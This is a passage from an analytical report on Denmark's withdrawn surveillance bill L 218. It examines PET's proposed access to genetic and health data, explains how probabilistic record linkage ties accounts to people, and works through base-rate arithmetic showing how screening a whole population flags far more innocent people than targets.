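Kristiansen's strongest legal objection concerns DNA. Denmark's national genome centre holds the complete genomes of some 40,000 to 50,000 people. He reads section 223 b of the Health Act as allowing the police to access these only in terrorism investigations, with concrete suspicion and a court order. L 218 would have required neither for a large dataset.

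In June 2025 he warned that a separate bill on a new health data agency, Digital Sundhed Danmark, would repeal section 223 b itself. The act that parliament passed, Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet's *Lov om ændring af sundhedsloven og forskellige andre love* of 29 December 2025, repeals section 223 and transfers the genome centre's role to the new agency, but leaves section 223 b alone. It also renames the chapter "The National Genome Database", which suggests that the chapter still contains provisions. Section 223 b therefore appears to be still in force.

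The protection may be weaker than it seems, because it covers the genome centre but not the other places that hold the same kind of data. According to Kristiansen, much of the centre's genome data is also in the regions' patient record systems. A research supercomputer holds readings for more than 500,000 people from DNA chips, which record selected points of the genome. About 140,000 of these readings come from iPSYCH, a psychiatric research project that analysed blood samples from newborns without informed consent. On his reading, PET could have asked the regions and universities for these as large datasets without approaching the genome centre.

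Genetic data also affect relatives. Kristiansen cites a 2015 Icelandic study that sequenced 2,636 people and used the results to infer genetic variants in more than 104,000 others who had not been sequenced. Denmark has good records of family ties, so a large genetic dataset could help identify people who never gave a sample.

The ministry did not dispute that genetic data could be included. Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 55 fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2025) applies the same test to them as to health data and does not mention section 223 b. In an accompanying letter to the Danish College of General Practitioners, however, Hummelgaard agreed that genetic data raise very special questions and that the bill might have to deal with them separately (Justitsministeriet, 27 August). He did not promise a change, but this was his most specific concession on any type of data.

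It is unclear whether PET ever wanted DNA. Kristiansen obtained confirmation that a search for the word "genetic" in the ministry's files had turned up documents in eight cases connected with L 218, from 2022 to 2025. He takes this as proof that genetic data were part of the preparations. But a word search would also find letters from people worried about genetic data, so the result is weak evidence of PET's plans. The obvious police use of DNA is to identify who left a trace at a crime scene. That kind of search is part of a specific case, so it is a poor reason to keep half a million people's DNA readings in an environment meant for searches that don't target anyone in particular.

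### Do health records carry a signal?

Neither the bill nor PET's prepared speech gave a use for health data. According to Kristiansen's September letter, Hummelgaard and PET's legal director, Morten Duus-Larsen, suggested at the hearing that psychiatric data could help identify mass shooters or terrorists.

Kristiansen's reply rests on a 2022 Campbell Collaboration review, which he had cited on his slides as finding no link between terrorism and mental illness. In the letter, he is more cautious. The review covered 56 studies with 73 samples and 13,648 people. It found no evidence that terrorists in general have diagnosed mental disorders more often than the rest of the population, and some estimates of the rate were lower. Kristiansen adds that personality disorders and depressive symptoms seemed to be more common among terrorists who act alone, though the data were thin and the studies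 had serious methodological weaknesses.

This exception matters because the minister and PET seem to have had lone attackers in mind. A review of terrorists cannot settle much about mass shooters without a political motive, who are a separate group. Given this exception, psychiatric records may well contain some signal for lone attackers, but PET could do little with it.

Kristiansen estimates that Denmark has at most two lone attackers a year and that about 10 per cent of the population, or 600,000 people, live with a mental disorder. A generous assumption is that 40 per cent of lone attackers have a diagnosis, four times the normal rate. That would mean 0.8 attackers a year among the 600,000, or one in 750,000, compared with one in 4.5 million among everyone else. Researchers would call this sixfold difference a strong association, but an officer looking at any one of the 600,000 would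 still have practically no reason to suspect that person. PET could answer that it would use a diagnosis only together with other traits. That is the main argument for joining the data, but nearly all the grounds for suspicion would then have to come from the other traits.

The records also contain errors. Kristiansen cites a Danish analysis from general practice in which about 14 per cent of patients wrongly had a code for type 2 diabetes, and a check of congenital heart disease in which more than a third of the registrations were wrong. Doctors can test for both of these physical illnesses. Kristiansen gives no figure for psychiatric diagnoses, which depend more on judgement.

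Health registers may have better uses than prediction, such as detecting false identities. A foreign agent posing as a Dane might have no childhood vaccinations and no record of seeing a doctor before the age of thirty. To find such gaps, PET would need to know only whether records exist, and an authority could tell it that without sharing their contents.

### What patients might hold back

Doctors need patients to tell them embarrassing and sometimes incriminating things. Kristiansen cites research showing that worries about security and privacy lead patients to withhold information from the people treating them. Other studies he cites found that public support for sharing health data for research falls markedly when commercial interests are involved. These studies don't measure what patients do when they think an intelligence service may read their records, and the size of that effect in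 Denmark is unknown. Patients would probably withhold more, since those with most to fear from the police are unlikely to worry less about PET than about a drug company.

He illustrates the risk with invented cases. In one, a young man with the beginnings of paranoia and radical ideas avoids treatment for fear that PET will register him. In another, a former extremist wants a psychologist's help to leave his circle but decides that asking is too dangerous. If such people stayed away, the health service would lose its chance to help the people PET hoped to find, and their diagnoses would be missing from the register.

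A rule limiting PET to a few narrow extracts would not necessarily reassure patients. Nobody would notify those whose records PET had copied, so patients could not tell whether PET held their diagnoses. The woman in Odense would have the same reason to be careful with her psychiatrist whether or not PET had requested her records.

Kristiansen points out that under L 218, researchers could no longer promise volunteers that their data would serve only research. He adds that ethics committees, which may approve register studies without consent when the risk is minimal, would have to judge that risk without knowing whether PET might take the data. International partners and drug companies might then hesitate to work with Danish registers. He gives no example of this, and there could be none yet because L 218 never took effect.

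## How linked records produce a name

Danish registers identify the woman in Odense by a ten-digit number, but her Facebook account has whatever name she typed when she opened it. Software searching for someone with both a psychosis diagnosis and a habit of angry comments about arms exports must first determine that the patient and the commenter are the same person. This step is called record linkage. Target discovery comes next, so any mistakes in the linkage carry over into it.

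### Matching an account to a person

Two Danish registers are easy to join because both use the same personal identity number, so software only has to check whether two numbers are equal. A clerk may have mistyped a number, or a patient may have borrowed someone else's health card, but such cases are rare enough that the result can be treated as exact. The PET Act lets PET use the number to identify people, and L 218 would not have changed that for large datasets.

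A Facebook account has a name, which may be a nickname or a maiden name, and perhaps a town, a photograph and a list of friends, but no identity number. The usual way to weigh such details goes back to a 1969 model by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, which is still widely used, according to *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016).

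The model needs two probabilities for each clue. The m-probability is the chance that the clue agrees when two records belong to the same person. It is below one because people move, marry and make typing errors. The u-probability is the chance that the clue agrees when the records belong to different people, in other words by coincidence. If a clue agrees, its match weight is the logarithm of the ratio between them:

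weight = log₂(m / u)

If the two records differ on a clue, the weight is log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u)), which is normally negative. The software adds the weights, and each extra point doubles the odds that the two records belong to the same person.

A shared rare name is stronger evidence that two records belong to the same person than a shared common one, because two people seldom have the same rare name by coincidence. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a survey of the field, gives the example that two records with the first name "Xander" are more likely to match than two with "John".

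This example uses two accounts with invented names and frequencies. One belongs to a Mette Nielsen and the other to a Ragnhild Thorsager, and both give Odense as their town. One Dane in 4,000, or 1,500 people, is named Mette Nielsen, while only three are named Ragnhild Thorsager. Nine account holders in ten use the name in the population register, and eight in ten give the right town. About one Dane in thirty lives in Odense. The software compares each account with every person in the register. Since only one of six million people owns the account, each person's score starts far below zero.

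| | Mette Nielsen | Ragnhild Thorsager |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (one in 6 million) | −22.5 | −22.5 |
| Name agrees | +11.8 | +20.8 |
| Town agrees | +4.6 | +4.6 |
| Total | −6.1 | +2.9 |
| Chance that this is the right person | 1.4% | 88% |

About fifty women called Mette Nielsen live in Odense, and the software cannot tell them apart. It would probably identify Ragnhild Thorsager, whose name is rarer, correctly, but even with a name that three people share it would be wrong about one time in eight.

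An account's friends can settle which Mette Nielsen it belongs to, because the population register records who is whose parent, child or sibling. Suppose the software has already matched one of the friends to the brother of one particular Mette Nielsen. If a sibling appears among an account's friends half the time and a given stranger one time in 10,000, this match adds 12.3 points and raises the probability that the account is hers from 1.4 to almost 99 per cent. The software could do something similar with her photograph if it had passport pictures to compare it with. But to identify a person with a common name in this way, it has to use the records of her family and friends, and it must first have identified them correctly.

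Adding the weights is correct only if the clues are independent of each other, and they often aren't. A surname that one Dane in 50,000 has may belong to a dozen people in a few blocks of Vollsmose, a housing estate in Odense where many immigrant families live. If the software takes its u-probability from the whole country, it will count a shared surname and a shared address as two strong coincidences instead of one. It will therefore score wrong matches too highly, mostly among minorities. Programmers can correct for this by using local name frequencies.

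The software then compares the total with two thresholds. It declares a match if the total is above the upper threshold and a non-match if it is below the lower one. In the simple version that *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) describes, a human reviews everything in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen error rates, a rule of this kind leaves the fewest pairs undecided. Even so, if the software went through four million accounts and left 2 per cent undecided, somebody at PET would have 80,000 cases to look at.

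Moving the thresholds reduces one type of error but increases the other. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) defines the two errors as the false match, which joins the records of two different people, and the missed match, which leaves one person's records unlinked. Statisticians can often tolerate some of each because they only need totals, but in a police database a false match attributes one person's comments to another.

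L 218 contained no threshold or error rate for linking. In the notes, Justitsministeriet did write that PET would not need to identify everyone in a dataset. PET could search the comments first and look for the names behind only the few accounts that stood out. This would spare most people from being identified, but it works only when all the evidence is in the comments. To find people with both a diagnosis and a habit of angry comments, the software must first link accounts to patients for everyone in the two datasets. Using health data to find targets would therefore mean putting names to accounts on a very large scale.

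### What happens when the match is wrong

Under a programme called Interstate Crosscheck, American states compared their voter lists by first name, last name and date of birth to find people who had registered, and perhaps voted, in two places. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, examined voting records from the 2012 presidential election to find out what such matches mean.

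In a working version of the study, Goel and colleagues counted more than two million cases in which two 2012 vote records shared a name and date of birth. Chance explains most of these matches, though they could be mistaken for widespread fraud. The 1,500 people called Mette Nielsen form more than a million pairs. If their ages are spread evenly over sixty years, any two have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of sharing a date of birth, so about fifty pairs should share one. The United States has far more people and many names that are much more common, so chance produces many more matches there.

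After subtracting the expected coincidences, Goel and colleagues estimated that about one voter in 4,000 had cast two ballots. An audit suggested that even this was too high, because small errors in the electronic records, such as a mark against the wrong voter, can make it look as if someone voted when they did not. For a group of states that shared social security numbers, the researchers could use those numbers to check the matches. They found that a suggested remedy, deleting the older of two registrations with the same name and date of birth, could have impeded about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented.

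The figure of 300 counts votes, not wrong matches, so it doesn't carry over to Denmark. Crosscheck also used only three clues, and modern software would use many more. The researchers could measure the damage only because they had an identity number to test the matches against. PET would have no such number for Facebook accounts, so it could learn its error rate only by investigating a sample of matches by hand, which would mean looking into the lives of innocent people.

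PET already has trouble with common names in its own files. When someone asks the oversight body to check whether PET is wrongly holding data about them, PET sometimes cannot tell whether an entry under that name refers to the applicant. Justitsministeriet described this problem in its walkthrough of the bill and proposed that PET should normally have to delete only data it could establish was about the applicant. This would avoid the poor outcome of gathering more data on several namesakes to answer one request, but it would also leave an entry in place when the match is uncertain.

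The bill offered some protection against false matches. The PET Act forbids PET to process misleading information, and according to the notes PET could breach this rule by rearranging a dataset so that items appear connected when they were not connected at the source. A Facebook comment attached to the wrong Mette Nielsen seems to fit that description, and PET would have to correct it. But somebody would first have to notice the error, and according to the notes, datasets are expected to go unread for long periods.

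### Errors already in the registers

Software that joins two registers by identity number can match every record to the right person and still carry over the errors in those records. Kristiansen's figure of about 14 per cent of patients with a wrong code for type 2 diabetes comes from a 2014 article by T. Greibe in a Danish journal for general practitioners. It presumably means 14 per cent of those who had the code, since far fewer than 14 per cent of Danes have the disease. Kristiansen also cites a 2014 study of the national diabetes register as showing similar inaccuracies, although its title attributes the difference between registers to differing definitions of the disease. Differing definitions are a separate problem, because a record can be correct by the rules of the people who made it and still mislead someone who doesn't know those rules.

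*Erroneous data* (2022), which Kristiansen co-wrote, accepts that many regard Danish registers as a model of quality but reports that reputable databases contain both good and poor data. Sweden has comparable registers, and a review by its National Board of Health and Welfare found that around 20 per cent of primary diagnosis codes were wrong. *Predictive modeling of structured electronic health records for adverse drug event detection*, which cites the review, adds that codes depend on how much the clinician knew when the patient arrived, and sometimes on billing. The ward in Odense may have entered psychosis in 2019 as a first guess. A psychiatrist who reads the whole record will see whether that diagnosis was later confirmed, but an extract of diagnosis codes may contain only the first guess.

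Errors in phone location data were more public. In August 2019 Danish prosecutors suspended the use of such data as evidence for two months and began re-examining about 10,700 cases, after the police found faults in the system that converted the telephone companies' data. Kristiansen writes that the authorities dropped or reopened hundreds of cases. He cites the newspaper Politiken, which found positions up to 100 kilometres off and phones that appeared to move across the country within seconds.

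PET would still have needed a court order for data from telephone companies. But the Danish Institute for Human Rights told the August hearing that data brokers sell location data from apps, which PET could have held as publicly available. Although app data and mast data have different faults, in both a wrong position looks exactly like a right one, so a search for people who were near a naval harbour will also return people wrongly placed there.

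### Four ways to search

Once the records are linked, software can search them for people, but the bill did not specify how. Justitsministeriet wrote only that IT systems would arrange the data to reveal unknown connections and departures from a "normal situation". There are four main methods, and PET could have used one or more of them.

The simplest method is a fixed profile. An analyst lists traits, and the software returns everyone who has all of them. PET's example of the saboteur with a new passport, an empty social media history and flights to naval towns is such a profile. This method needs no past cases, only a theory of what the target looks like, and anyone who can read the list can challenge it. It fails when the theory is wrong, or when the description fits the targets but also fits many other people. A profile of "psychosis and more than thirty hostile comments in two years"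 would return the woman in Odense whether or not those two traits have anything to do with violence. The software would also have to decide which comments are hostile, and it may well count one that quotes a threat in order to condemn it.

A network search starts with people the police already know, follows their contacts, shared addresses or replies to each other's posts, and returns the people most closely connected to them. This is old police work done faster, and for organised groups it is probably the most productive of the four. Its weakness is that it quickly takes in too many people. If each person has 150 contacts, two steps reach 22,500 people and three steps more than three million. Real circles overlap, so the true numbers are lower, but the software must stop after a step or two or rank people by how many known suspects they are tied to. Ranking favours people who know many others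 for innocent reasons, such as a football coach, an imam or a municipal youth worker. The woman in Odense could come up because a man PET is watching often answers her comments.

In an anomaly search, the software learns what most people's records look like and returns the records that differ most. This suits some of PET's aims, particularly detecting false identities through missing vaccination and school records, but a refugee who arrived at age thirty has the same gaps. Kristiansen gives two more examples of people the search could also flag: a business traveller who often changes planes in Istanbul and a farmer who buys fertiliser every spring.

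The more traits the software compares, the more people will be unusual in at least one of them. If it compares everyone on a hundred unrelated traits and calls the most extreme 1 per cent on each trait abnormal, 63 per cent of the population will be abnormal in some respect. False matches create more anomalies. If the software merges the records of two women called Mette Nielsen, the result is one person with two jobs and two family doctors who appears to be in Aalborg and Odense on the same morning. An anomaly search therefore tends to find linkage errors before it finds any spies.

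The last method is a learned score. The software compares the records of people whom the police later found to be terrorists with the records of people who were not, and works out which combinations of traits distinguish the two groups. It then scores everyone else on those traits. Banks score loan applicants this way, but they have many thousands of past loans to learn from, and there are far fewer terrorism cases.

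### Sixty-six past cases

Kristiansen reports that Danish courts handed down 49 terrorism convictions, concerning 48 people, between 2002 and 2021. He takes the count from *Indsatsen over for terrordømte og radikaliserede indsatte under varetægt og afsoning* (2021), a report on terrorists in Danish prisons by the inter-ministerial group Bjelkegruppen. Courts convicted another 18 people in 2022, a record year, bringing the total to about 66 people in two decades. Later convictions will have added to the number, but not by enough to matter here.

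They also did very different things. Most of the 2022 convictions were for unlawful travel to conflict zones, and most cases involved people who fought in Syria or supported Islamic State. Kristiansen notes that no Danish court has ever convicted anyone of a completed act of terrorism under the main provision. Omar El-Hussein, who killed two people in Copenhagen in February 2015, is missing from the figures because the police shot him dead. Bjelkegruppen found that extremist prisoners had become more varied in ideology, capability, sex and length of sentence over the preceding decade. A score learned from all 66 would measure how closely someone resembles the average of people who have little in common.

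With so few cases and so many traits, the software will also find patterns that mean nothing. Suppose one Dane in ten has each of 5,000 traits, from a bus route to a brand of shoe, and none of the traits has any connection with terrorism. About five of the 48 people convicted up to 2021 should have any given trait. By chance alone, about eleven of the traits will appear in twelve or more of the 48, and so look at least two and a half times as common among terrorists as among other people. The software cannot tell these chance patterns from real signs, and adding another register produces more of them. Kristiansen cites a 1968 result by the engineer G. F. Hughes, who showed that with a fixed number of examples a classifier first gets better as it receives more variables and then gets worse.

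Testing has the same problem. The usual procedure is to set aside some of the known cases and see whether the score finds them. If PET set aside 13 and the score found 12, that result would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 64 and almost 100 per cent, so the score might miss one terrorist in a hundred or one in three.

Past cases also go out of date. Adam Diderichsen of the Royal Danish Defence College told the August hearing that this kind of technology works best when the phenomenon is common and stable over time and a wrong identification does no serious harm. A score trained on Danish convictions would draw on a good deal of data about young men who wanted to go to Syria around 2014. It would have almost none about a gang member whom Russia hires for an assassination, the threat that occupied PET this autumn, or about teenagers who trade right-wing extremist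 videos on a gaming platform. It would also have little data about foreign spies, many of whom, as Kristiansen points out, are only visiting and hardly appear in Danish registers.

PET could work around the shortage, but none of the options is very good. It could learn from foreign cases, since Europe has many more. But French attackers, for example, aren't in Danish health registers, so this would work for social media posts and not for the register data that made L 218 so contentious. PET could also include everyone who has worried a teacher or a social worker. That would supply thousands of examples, but the software would then learn to identify people who worry teachers and social workers rather than people likely to carry out attacks.

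These objections apply to one of the four methods, the trained system. If PET had kept its assurance that algorithms would not profile people, much of Kristiansen's criticism would be irrelevant, because a fixed profile or a network search needs no training cases. But PET would still have too few known terrorists to test whether a fixed profile worked.

### What police software does now

The notes to the bill mention that PET has already bought an analysis platform, which has made it easier to find, link and visualise data as far as the present rules allow. Such platforms generally take rows from many sources, turn them into entries for people, phones, addresses and vehicles, and show the connections on a screen. The linking described in part one is built in. An officer who opens a person's entry sees whatever the software has attached to that name, but may not see how certain each match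 is.

Language models have made it easier to read the records, which used to be the hardest part. Palantir, which sold the Danish police their platform, has offered a product called AIP since 2023. It connects language models to a customer's own data, so the user can ask a question in ordinary words and the model turns it into searches and summarises the results. There seems to be no public information on whether PET uses anything like this.

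For target discovery, an analyst could describe what to look for, and such a model could read every comment in a dataset and mark the ones that approve of violence, whether in Danish, Arabic or Russian. This avoids the shortage of Danish terrorism cases to train on, and for the gaming-platform example it would probably work much better than a list of forbidden words. But the description is still a fixed profile, written in prose. It is also harder to inspect than a list of traits, because nobody can say exactly what the model counted as approval.

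Language models also strengthen record linkage, because they can infer personal details from ordinary text. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that the models could infer where Reddit users lived and how old they were from passing remarks. If the woman in Odense had used a pseudonym, her complaints about a night shift, a bus route and a closed ward might narrow her down as effectively as her name. The match weight of such a remark is unknown, though, because nobody has counted how many people would complain about that bus, the way a clerk can count how many have a given surname.

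In the walkthrough, Justitsministeriet illustrated the separate provision on IT development with a modest example, saying that PET might need a quantity of pictures to build a system that recognises weapons in larger datasets. That is a sensible use, because pictures of weapons exist in very large numbers and anyone can see whether the software identified one correctly.

### How a search aimed at nobody finds somebody

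L 218 dealt with all these methods in two provisions. Section 10 d, the one that permitted target discovery, required the processing to be potentially important to PET's tasks and not directed at specific persons or organisations. The list of permitted operations was open-ended, so the second condition was the main limit on the processing.

According to Justitsministeriet's notes, PET would not be able to use section 10 d, for example, to search for a person it was already investigating, to look up an applicant for security clearance or a possible informant, or to program a system to gather evidence about somebody.

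A search by description is not directed at a specific person, even if only one person fits. For example, a query for everyone in Funen with a psychosis diagnosis and more than thirty hostile comments names nobody, though it may return a single woman. The same applies to Justitia's example, in which PET combines health, social-service and online data to identify a potential future offender. Each step would be lawful under section 10 d as long as the analyst did not start with anyone in mind.

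The dividing line is therefore the purpose of the search, not its result. The ministry's walkthrough describes processing as directed at persons when, for example, its aim is to learn about particular people. But a description can identify someone as exactly as a name. An analyst who has heard of a 34-year-old warehouse worker in Odense could enter her age, job and town and get her file without entering her name. That would be against the rules, but the query would look like any other in the log. Dataetisk Råd warned at the hearing that general analyses could be used to get around the ban on searching for individuals. Checking how many people each query returned would at least catch the most obvious cases, but the bill did not require this.

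When the ordinary Danish police run general analyses across their data sources, for instance to prevent crime, a 2017 order requires them to use pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. They may identify people only when strictly necessary. L 218 had no such requirement for PET, although its datasets would have covered far more people whom the police had no reason to know about.

Section 10 f made the results of a successful search subject to the ordinary rules of the PET Act. PET would have to file the analysis that singled out the woman in a case under her name. The normal deletion rules would apply to that case, and she could again ask the oversight body to check whether PET was wrongly holding data about her. She would regain this right when PET took an interest in her, but would not know that it had.

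In the notes, the ministry also warned that analyses made by IT systems can contain errors, be discriminatory or otherwise be unfit as a basis for opening an inquiry into a person. It therefore assumed that PET would assess results critically, as it does today, and open an inquiry only where there are grounds. The ministry described the risk fairly, but left it to the officer who reads the result to deal with it. Section 10 f does not require PET to record the software's estimate of how likely it was that the account holder and the patient were the same woman, which is the first thing that officer would need to know.

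Another paragraph of section 10 f has the odd effect of placing the most legal requirements on the search method with the best grounds for suspicion. It provides that joining data may never loosen the rules that applied to them before. If PET wants to combine a large dataset with its existing files, for instance by looking up a list of known extremists in a copy of a forum, it must have a basis in the ordinary rules. A network search that starts from suspects would thus have to meet the ordinary conditions, while a profile or anomaly search that starts from no particular person could run under section 10 d. The ordinary conditions aren't very demanding, and the paragraph has a reasonable purpose, which is to keep the looser rules from spreading to data held under stricter ones.

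Only a copy of what the search found goes into the woman's case. The dataset stays in the separate environment, along with everything else she wrote, so the next analysis can find her again.

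## How many innocent people are flagged

An officer who sees the name of the woman in Odense on a list of hits cannot tell whether her hit is right. At best, the officer can know how often hits from that kind of search are right. That rate depends on how good the software is, but even more on how rare its targets are.

### Precision and the base rate

Adam Diderichsen worked through an example at the August hearing, in slides that Folketinget published. He assumed that 600 of Denmark's six million residents are possible terrorists, and that an analysis tool flags 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

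| | Targets | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 540 | 59,994 | 60,534 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 5,939,406 | 5,939,466 |
| Total | 600 | 5,999,400 | 6,000,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the population that belongs to the group sought, here 600 in six million, or 0.01 per cent. *Sensitivity* is the share of these targets that the tool flags, here 540 out of 600. *Specificity* is the share of everyone else that it correctly does not flag, here 99 per cent. The remaining 1 per cent is the false positive rate, and each of the 59,994 innocent people flagged is a *false positive*. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who are targets, here 540 out of 60,534, or 0.9 per cent.

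A person flagged by the tool has less than a one in a hundred chance of being a terrorist, even though the tool is right about 99 per cent of innocent people. Innocent people outnumber targets by about ten thousand to one, so the 1 per cent of them who are wrongly flagged are a far larger group than the 90 per cent of targets who are correctly flagged. An officer who hears the 99 per cent figure may mistake it for the chance that a flagged person is a terrorist. Overall accuracy, the share of all people whom a tool classifies correctly, doesn't help either, because a tool that flagged nobody would be 99.99 per cent accurate.

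The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The first product, 0.00009 in Diderichsen's example, is the share of the population that the tool flags correctly. The second, about 0.01, is the share that it flags wrongly.

In his September letter, Kristiansen assumed a harsher case of six terrorists, one per million residents, and a tool with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity. It would flag five or six of the terrorists along with about 300,000 innocent people, or roughly 50,000 for each terrorist. With 60 terrorists instead of six, about one in 5,300 people flagged would be a terrorist.

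### Where the figures come from

All of these accuracy figures are assumptions. Neither Diderichsen nor Kristiansen had measurements from a Danish system, and the numbers of targets are guesses that differ by a factor of a hundred. Much of that gap comes from how a target is defined. Perhaps six people in Denmark are preparing an attack, 600 might one day do so, and several thousand might briefly interest an analyst. A broader definition improves precision, but a hit then gives less reason to act on the person flagged.

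Kristiansen thinks even 95 per cent is unrealistically high. He compares PET's task with AI that reads mammograms, which has large amounts of uniform data and whose diagnoses can be confirmed with a tissue sample. In a 2023 meta-analysis, such AI had a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 86 per cent. He calculates that a specificity of 70 to 80 per cent would produce 1.2 to 1.8 million false hits in Denmark.

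That last figure is unrealistic, because specificity is partly a choice. Most software of this kind gives each person a score, and the analyst decides how high a score counts as a hit. PET would not accept a list of 1.8 million names, so it would raise the threshold until the list was manageable, and would miss more real targets as a result. PET could also measure its false positive rate quite easily, because almost everyone in Denmark is innocent and the rate is close to the share of people flagged. It could not measure its sensitivity with so few known cases. The 90 per cent sensitivity in Diderichsen's example is therefore more of a guess than the 1 per cent false positive rate, which PET could set itself.

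The examples overstate the software's usefulness in one respect, because they count targets the authorities already know. Kristiansen cites an article by Diderichsen in the newspaper Politiken, which argues that most of the people such a system would correctly identify fall into this group. If PET already knew three-quarters of the 540, the search would find 135 new targets among some 60,000 false hits, so only about one in 445 of the unfamiliar people flagged would be a real target.

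### How good the software would have to be

For half of all hits to be right in Diderichsen's example, the false hits would have to fall from 59,994 to 540. The tool could then flag no more than one in 11,110 innocent people, a specificity of about 99.991 per cent. In Kristiansen's case, the same precision would require flagging fewer than one in a million. Better sensitivity would help much less. If Diderichsen's tool found all 600 targets instead of 540, precision would rise only from 0.89 to 0.99 per cent.

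Half is an arbitrary standard, since police routinely follow up tips that are more likely to be false than true. A well-known argument against mass surveillance, published in Slate (2015), goes too far in calling it "statistically impossible" to find terrorists this way. It held that no security technology could achieve even a false positive rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, Diderichsen's tool would produce about 6,000 false hits, and one hit in twelve would be right. That is a poor list, but a security service could work through 6,500 names if the stakes were high enough.

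Hummelgaard answered Kristiansen's letter on 24 October 2025, in Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 58 fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2025). He wrote that the letter seemed to assume that PET could collect all information about all Danes and would use AI alone to predict who was a terrorist. He also wrote that it rested on mistaken ideas about the size and nature of the datasets, but he gave no figures of his own. But PET did intend to use AI for this kind of search. It had reported in September, in Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 35 fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2025), that it was testing AI tools, such as language models that recognise symbols or characteristic ways of writing. It said such tools could quickly find worrying profiles in large datasets, including people planning terrorist attacks.

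The arithmetic is the same whether software or officers do the screening. But testing a whole population once with a single test is a crude model of how an intelligence service works. The American researchers Jensen, Rattigan and Blau made this objection in *Information Awareness* (2003), when the US military was developing a data-mining programme called Total Information Awareness. They complained that most technical critiques relied on simplistic assumptions about the data, the software and the design of the whole system. Jensen reported that a more realistic simulation could, under certain conditions, be made substantially more accurate. In Denmark there are four obvious ways to improve on the single test, and we can use Diderichsen's numbers to calculate what each would achieve.

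### Examining only the top of the list

If the software scores everyone, PET can investigate people from the highest score down until it runs out of staff. How many real targets it would find depends on how the scores are distributed. The table below assumes that the scores of targets and of innocent people follow two bell curves of the same width. One column uses Diderichsen's figures. The other describes a weaker tool that gives a target a higher score than an innocent person 70 per cent of the time. Kristiansen reports that tools for predicting crime by individuals usually achieve between 60 and 75 per cent on this measure in independent studies.

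| People examined, from the top | Real targets found, Diderichsen's tool | Real targets found, weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| 60,534 | 540 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 447 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 284 | 1 |
| 100 | 89 | 0.2 |

With Diderichsen's tool, ranking solves most of the problem. Nearly nine in ten of the top hundred would be real targets, although PET would miss the other 511 targets. With the weaker tool, PET would have to examine five lists of a hundred people to expect a single target. Whether ranking helps therefore depends on how accurate the score is. Kristiansen expects PET's score to be no better than those of the crime-prediction tools. That may be too pessimistic, because those tools mostly compare convicted people with each other, and it is easier to distinguish an attacker from a population that includes toddlers and pensioners. But Diderichsen's tool would rank 99.5 per cent of pairs correctly,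 which seems far too optimistic.

The bell curves are also optimistic about the highest scores, where a few odd records can distort the ranking. If the software wrongly merged the records of one innocent person in 10,000 and the result looked extremely alarming, 600 innocent people would get top scores. The top hundred would then be mostly errors, however well the score worked for everyone else. Ranking works only if the highest scores are the most reliable, and extreme scores are often a sign of bad data.

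### Screening a smaller group

In its answer to Kristiansen, the ministry pointed to datasets much smaller than the whole population. Besides the licence holders and benefit payments, Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 31 fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2025) lists a journal's publication database and part of a social media site's content.

Screening a smaller group produces fewer false hits, but it does not by itself make a hit more reliable. Suppose PET screens 20,000 licence holders, two of whom are targets, the same rate as among other Danes. The tool would flag about two targets and 200 innocent people, and precision would still be 0.9 per cent. Kristiansen makes a similar point about leaving out young children and people over 80, which, with his figures, would cut the population screened from six million to four million and leave about 200,000 false alarms.

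Searching a smaller group makes the hits more accurate only if the group contains a higher proportion of targets. If 200 of 20,000 people who write in extremist forums were targets, the base rate would be 1 per cent, a hundred times higher than in the population. The tool would flag 180 targets and 198 innocent people, so almost half of the people flagged would be targets. In PET's example of boys using a gaming platform to discuss an attack, the adviser's tip raises the base rate before any software runs.

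But the tool must work as well inside the group as it did outside. A tool that recognises targets mainly by their extremist comments would be much less useful in an extremist forum, where nearly everyone writes such comments. PET would be using the same evidence to choose the group and then to choose people within it. If the tool flagged half of the innocent members, it would produce 9,900 false hits and precision would fall below 2 per cent.

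Kristiansen accepts that AI could help PET assess, say, 600 people it had already identified as at risk of radicalisation. He correctly objects that L 218 was not limited to this. The ministry is also right that nothing in the bill obliged PET to screen everyone. It is harder to see why PET would need suspicionless collection if its best results came from groups it had some reason to look at.

In the most convincing example on the ministry's list, PET could obtain a register of mainly foreign customers who had ordered goods abroad and search it for addresses that foreign intelligence services use. Very few innocent people have parcels sent to such an address, so the false positive rate would be tiny even in a register of millions. Some hits would still be innocent people, such as neighbours in the same building. But PET would start from addresses it already knew to be suspicious, rather than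 try to recognise a spy by habits or opinions.

### A second check

The ministry expected PET to assess hits critically and not treat them as proof. But when a member of parliament asked which technical mechanisms would detect and correct errors, the ministry named none. It replied in *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 36 fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (Justitsministeriet, 2025) that the PET Act does not regulate the service's analytical tools and that the bill would not either.

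Suppose the reviewers are very good and clear 99 per cent of the false hits while keeping 90 per cent of the real ones. That leaves 486 targets and about 600 innocent people, so precision rises from under 1 per cent to 45 per cent. Reviewing the hits in this way is the strongest answer to Diderichsen's calculation. Medical screening works the same way, since doctors follow up a suspicious mammogram with a tissue sample before they operate.

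Reviewing the 60,534 hits would be expensive, though. At half an hour each, it would take about 30,000 hours, or a year's work for about nineteen people. Half an hour is also very little time to establish that a stranger is harmless. The software would miss 60 of the 600 targets and the reviewers would dismiss another 54, for a total loss of 114.

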